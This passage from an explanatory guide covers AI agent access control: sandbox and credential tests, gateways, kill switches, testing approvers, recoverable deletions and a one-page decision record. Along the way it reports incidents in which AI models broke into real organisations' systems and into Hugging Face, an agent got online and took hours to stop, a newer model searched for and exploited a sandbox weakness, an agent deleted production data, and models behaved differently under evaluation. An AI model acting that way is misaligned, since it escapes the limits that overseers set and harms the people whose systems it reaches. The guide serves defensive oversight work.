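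This view assumes that checks take little time and effort, that the rules can recognise harmful actions and that agents can't avoid the gateway. Yirifi, which calls its gateway essential, cites a delay of less than 12 milliseconds per check. That delay is negligible, but the figure excludes the work of writing rules and the time people spend on approvals. In the blog post's example, a simple rule that allows the agent to send refund emails would have allowed this one. To block it, the rule would also need to compare the recipient with the order.

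NHI Management Group, which publishes advice on securing software identities, accepts that teams can skip a gateway for isolated agents that read only public data, if they document the decision. It considers a gateway much harder to put off once an agent can write, buy, deploy or query regulated data. This is close to the procedure above, but "write" is too broad, because the coding agent writes to its test database without putting anything at risk.

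Giving agents less autonomy doesn't by itself resolve the disagreement. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorted 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found every kind at both levels of autonomy it compared. The level affected the form of the failure, how far it spread and whether anyone could undo it. What users could see, stop and reverse depended on both the model and how the organisation had set up the agent.

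The best argument for putting a gateway in front of every agent is that operators misjudge which agents are harmless. PocketOS thought its token was only for web domains, and a company that makes the same mistake could wrongly decide that an agent doesn't need a gateway. But the same mistake would also weaken a gateway, because an agent that finds a forgotten token can use it to bypass the gateway.

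## Checking the decision and knowing when to revisit it

An operator can catch many misjudgements by testing the arrangement before the agent starts real work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened without such a test. A partner company ran hacking exercises for Claude in environments that both companies believed were offline, and the instructions told Claude it had no internet access. The environments were connected to the internet, and in three incidents Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations, mostly believing that these were part of the exercise. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not find them until late July. Neither of the two organisations it could reach had noticed. Anthropic concedes that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped to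 reveal the problem sooner. Trying to open a public web page from inside the environments would probably have been enough to reveal it.

### Testing direct access

The tests should run inside the agent's own sandbox, under its user account and with its actual tokens.

1. Search for credentials. Before the search, have a colleague hide a fake key somewhere unlikely. If the search misses it, it could miss a real one too.
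2. Use each token for something outside its scope, such as opening a second repository. Then use it for something it should permit. An expired token fails everywhere, which can look like a pass.
3. Try to connect to each production address and to an ordinary public website. A colleague should confirm that the same addresses respond from elsewhere, because a mistyped address also fails.
4. Leave a marker file, destroy the sandbox, rebuild it and repeat the first three tests. The marker should be gone, and the old sandbox's tokens should no longer work.

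If the marker survives, the operator isn't destroying the folder that holds it, and the agent may be keeping other things there. Once the tests work, a script can run them at every rebuild. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a more ambitious version, in which the company's models would continuously test its research environments with simulated attacks.

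### Testing a gateway

Complete mediation needs a test at the protected system as well as in the sandbox. At the ticket company, a blocked connection from the sandbox shows only that the network rules work. An engineer should also call the billing service from a computer that can connect to it, using the token the agent presents to the gateway. If the billing service refuses the call, it will still be protected from calls made with that token if someone makes a mistake in the network rules.

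Next, the engineer can switch off a test copy of the gateway and ask the agent for a refund that the rules allow. The refund should fail, and the engineer should check an hour later that it still hasn't gone through, in case the agent found another route. When the gateway is back on, the engineer should check whether it carries out requests saved during the outage. If the agent asked five times, the customer might receive five refunds.

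The operator also needs to know how quickly someone can stop the agent, because good detection and a sensible rule don't guarantee a quick stop. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timeline of the September incident that led OpenAI to pause training. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent first got a question through to an outside chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had written that staff should pause a run if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert.

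OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and also halts the output if the system itself goes down. A smaller company can follow Podala Narasimha, who recommends rehearsing a single action that revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its running copies, cuts its network access and ends its gateway sessions. An engineer can test this by having the agent issue a series of pretend refunds, triggering the stop partway through, and counting how many refunds still go through.

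Approvers need testing too. Planting a bad request can show whether they read what they approve, which the 93% acceptance rate for Claude Code's requests can't. The ticket company could send its approvers a request to refund order 1128 alongside a customer's message about order 1182. Both should be dummy orders, so that a wrong approval doesn't refund real money. Approvers should know that such tests happen but not when, and some tests should arrive late in a busy afternoon.

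Rejecting a few bad requests is weak evidence of reliability, because an approver who misses one in four still has about a 6% chance of rejecting ten in a row. One missed bad request is more informative, especially if the approver can't say what they checked. The usual remedy is to send the approver fewer requests or to show the order number and the customer's message side by side.

### Testing the undo on the agent's own route

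An undo that works for a person in a dashboard may not work for an agent that calls the same service from a program. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, describes how one customer learned this. The customer's database wouldn't start because two volumes were using the same folder. On 13 April the customer deleted one of them through Railway's API, and it turned out to hold the production data.

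A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions made in the dashboard, for which Railway emailed a link to undo them. The API documentation warned that deletion was permanent, but someone who had read only the page about volumes could easily have expected to have 48 hours to reverse it. Eleven days later, the PocketOS agent used the same API call.

The customer had also asked whether Railway had any backup of its own. The reply didn't mention the offsite disaster backups that Railway described after the PocketOS incident. If recovery depends on which employee answers a support request, the operator shouldn't count it as a tested undo.

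Railway has since extended the 48 hours to the API, but customers can still get the restore wrong. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (Anonymous, 2026), a customer who had accidentally deleted a development database tried to recover it by reattaching the volume from the command line. The command reported success, and the volume was listed as attached and "Ready", but the customer couldn't open any of its files and lost the data. Railway's support bot explained that a deleted volume is frozen and has to be restored through the link Railway emails to the workspace's administrators. An engineer who isn't an administrator would therefore need an administrator to read the email in time.

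Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a more consistent design. Users of this image-recognition service can delete and restore projects through the dashboard, the API or the command line, and deleted items stay in the trash for 30 days. But users can empty the trash immediately, and deleting a project cancels any training jobs in progress, which might not restart when the project is restored.

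The operator should test the whole sequence by creating a disposable volume with a few records, deleting it with the agent's token and tool, and asking whoever would be on duty on a weekend to restore it. If the records don't come back, the deletion is permanent, even if it is documented as recoverable.

### Changes that should reopen the decision

Tests describe an arrangement on one day. The table shows how later changes at the ticket company could alter a grade.

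| Change | Grade before | Grade after | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent gets an email connector | Disposable | Lasting | Nobody can recall the messages it sends |
| A developer copies 500 real bookings into the test database | Disposable | Lasting | A leak would expose customers |
| The agent starts keeping notes between sessions | Disposable | Recoverable | A rebuild no longer removes a bad instruction, so someone must restore clean notes |
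| Pushes that updated a preview site start updating the live site | Disposable | Lasting | The agent's code can now email customers |
| Concert venues start keeping seating plans on a test site | Disposable | Recoverable with a tested backup, otherwise lasting | Wiping the site now destroys people's work |
| The operator switches to a more capable model | Any | The same for each action, but the inventory may grow | The model may find access that the old one didn't |

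You can recover from a bad instruction in the agent's saved notes only if following it can't cause lasting harm. If the agent can also send email, it could cause such harm before anyone finds the instruction.

Anthropic notes that the owner of a remote tool can change how it behaves at any time after a customer approves it. The company advises testing tools from outside its reviewed directory on fake data first. That test needs repeating when a tool's description or permissions change, and occasionally even if neither has changed.

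A more capable model may get past sandbox limits that held only because its predecessor gave up. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's earlier models tended to stop at a sandbox's limits, whereas a newer one kept looking for ways past them. In about an hour, it found a weakness that let it post its results publicly, something earlier models had given up on.

Newer models can be more careful too. In Anthropic's three incidents, the oldest model carried on after recognising that its target was real, and only the newest stopped on its own. Anthropic cautions that this wasn't a controlled comparison, so a new model is a reason to repeat the tests, and the results should determine whether its access changes.

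Growing dependence on a tool is the hardest change to notice. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access and checks its permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually start trusting its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The agent's permissions never changed, but as other agents came to rely on it, a mistake or attack could affect more of the organisation.

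The agencies recommend logging changes to permissions and regularly comparing the list of approved agents with those running. Neither would detect venue staff saving seating plans on a test site. A simple precaution is to announce that all data on the site will be wiped every Monday, and then to wipe it on schedule, so that anyone who depends on the site will soon complain.

### Expanding and withdrawing access

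The agencies advise organisations to start with limited access and autonomy, then use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand them or roll them back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar progression for its models, from sandboxed research to use by staff to public release, with different safeguards at each stage. For agents that manage live services, Podala Narasimha suggests allowing only reading and proposing at first, then expanding one class of action at a time. Deletions would need approval even in development and would remain forbidden in production.

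The ticket company could introduce its overnight restart agent in stages. At first, the agent only proposes restarts, and an engineer decides whether to carry them out. Later, the gateway carries them out after approval. If that goes well, the agent can restart the seat-map service by itself up to twice a night, while restarts of other services still need approval.

The best evidence for moving to the next stage is a comparison of the agent's proposals with the engineers' decisions, along with a test showing that the new limit works. To be 95% confident from proposals alone that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong, the company would need about 3,000 without a mistake, which would take about ten months at ten a night. A smaller sample may be enough for restarts, which an engineer can put right, but not for payouts.

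Purpose-built tests are useful, but the agencies warn that models can change their behaviour during an evaluation, so an agent may look safer in these tests than it is. Results from real work should therefore count for more. OpenAI found that when a model improved on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in actual use. A company can build such tests from its own near misses. A long period without complaints is weak evidence that an agent is safe, and especially weak evidence that it hasn't leaked data.

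Withdrawing access should require much less evidence than granting it. One action outside the task, one working credential missing from the inventory or one failed test is enough reason to suspend the access involved while someone investigates. The agencies recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and reviewing actions that a safeguard or a person refused first. Even when the gateway blocks an action, the agent's attempt may point to a problem. Many refused actions will be harmless requests blocked by an overly strict rule, in which case the rule needs changing.

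After its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each type of work separately. Some types resumed under the new controls, others needed further changes, and many runs involving its Astra models were still paused in mid-August. OpenAI acknowledges that this brought great cost and delays. A company can suspend access promptly more easily if it has planned how people will do the work without the agent.

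### A one-page decision record

The agencies want organisations to define who owns the risk of each system. A written record can name that owner and preserve the reasons for the decision, so that a later reader can tell when they no longer apply. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and treats full evidence-based arguments, like those in aviation, as a long-term aim. One page is enough for most companies' agents. The following example is for the ticket company's agent that has both direct and mediated access.

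| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and task | Investigates and fixes faults in the booking page |
| Owner | R. Osei, web team lead; T. Marsh when Osei is away |
| Reach | Directly: the page's private code and invented bookings. Through the gateway: one live booking at a time, without contact details, and resending a ticket |
| Worst outcome | An instruction hidden in a booking's notes makes the agent leak the code and up to 50 bookings, the daily limit. Lasting, but the company could survive it |
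| Decision | Direct access in the sandbox and to the agent's own branch; gateway for live bookings and tickets; no access to cancellations |
| Reasons | A rebuild removes the agent's changes in the sandbox; a colleague reviews code before it goes live; some faults appear only with real bookings |
| Known gap | The gateway can't tell whether a booking is relevant to the fault |
| Tests, 3–4 December 2026 | Search found the planted key and no others; GitHub refused a second repository; the live database was unreachable; the booking system refused a direct call; no tickets went out while the gateway was off |
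| How to stop it | Revoke its gateway identity and GitHub token; took 40 seconds in rehearsal |
| Suspend access if | The agent contacts an unlisted address, or any test fails |
| Reopen the decision if | It gets a new connector, token or model; real data enters the sandbox; it keeps notes between sessions; its branch starts deploying to the live site; or people come to depend on its test site |
| Next review | 8 March 2027 |

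The owner should have the authority to switch the agent off without asking anyone. The launcher that starts each session can also check the review date and block new sessions once it has passed. An overdue review then stops the agent's work, which gives people a reason to complete the review.
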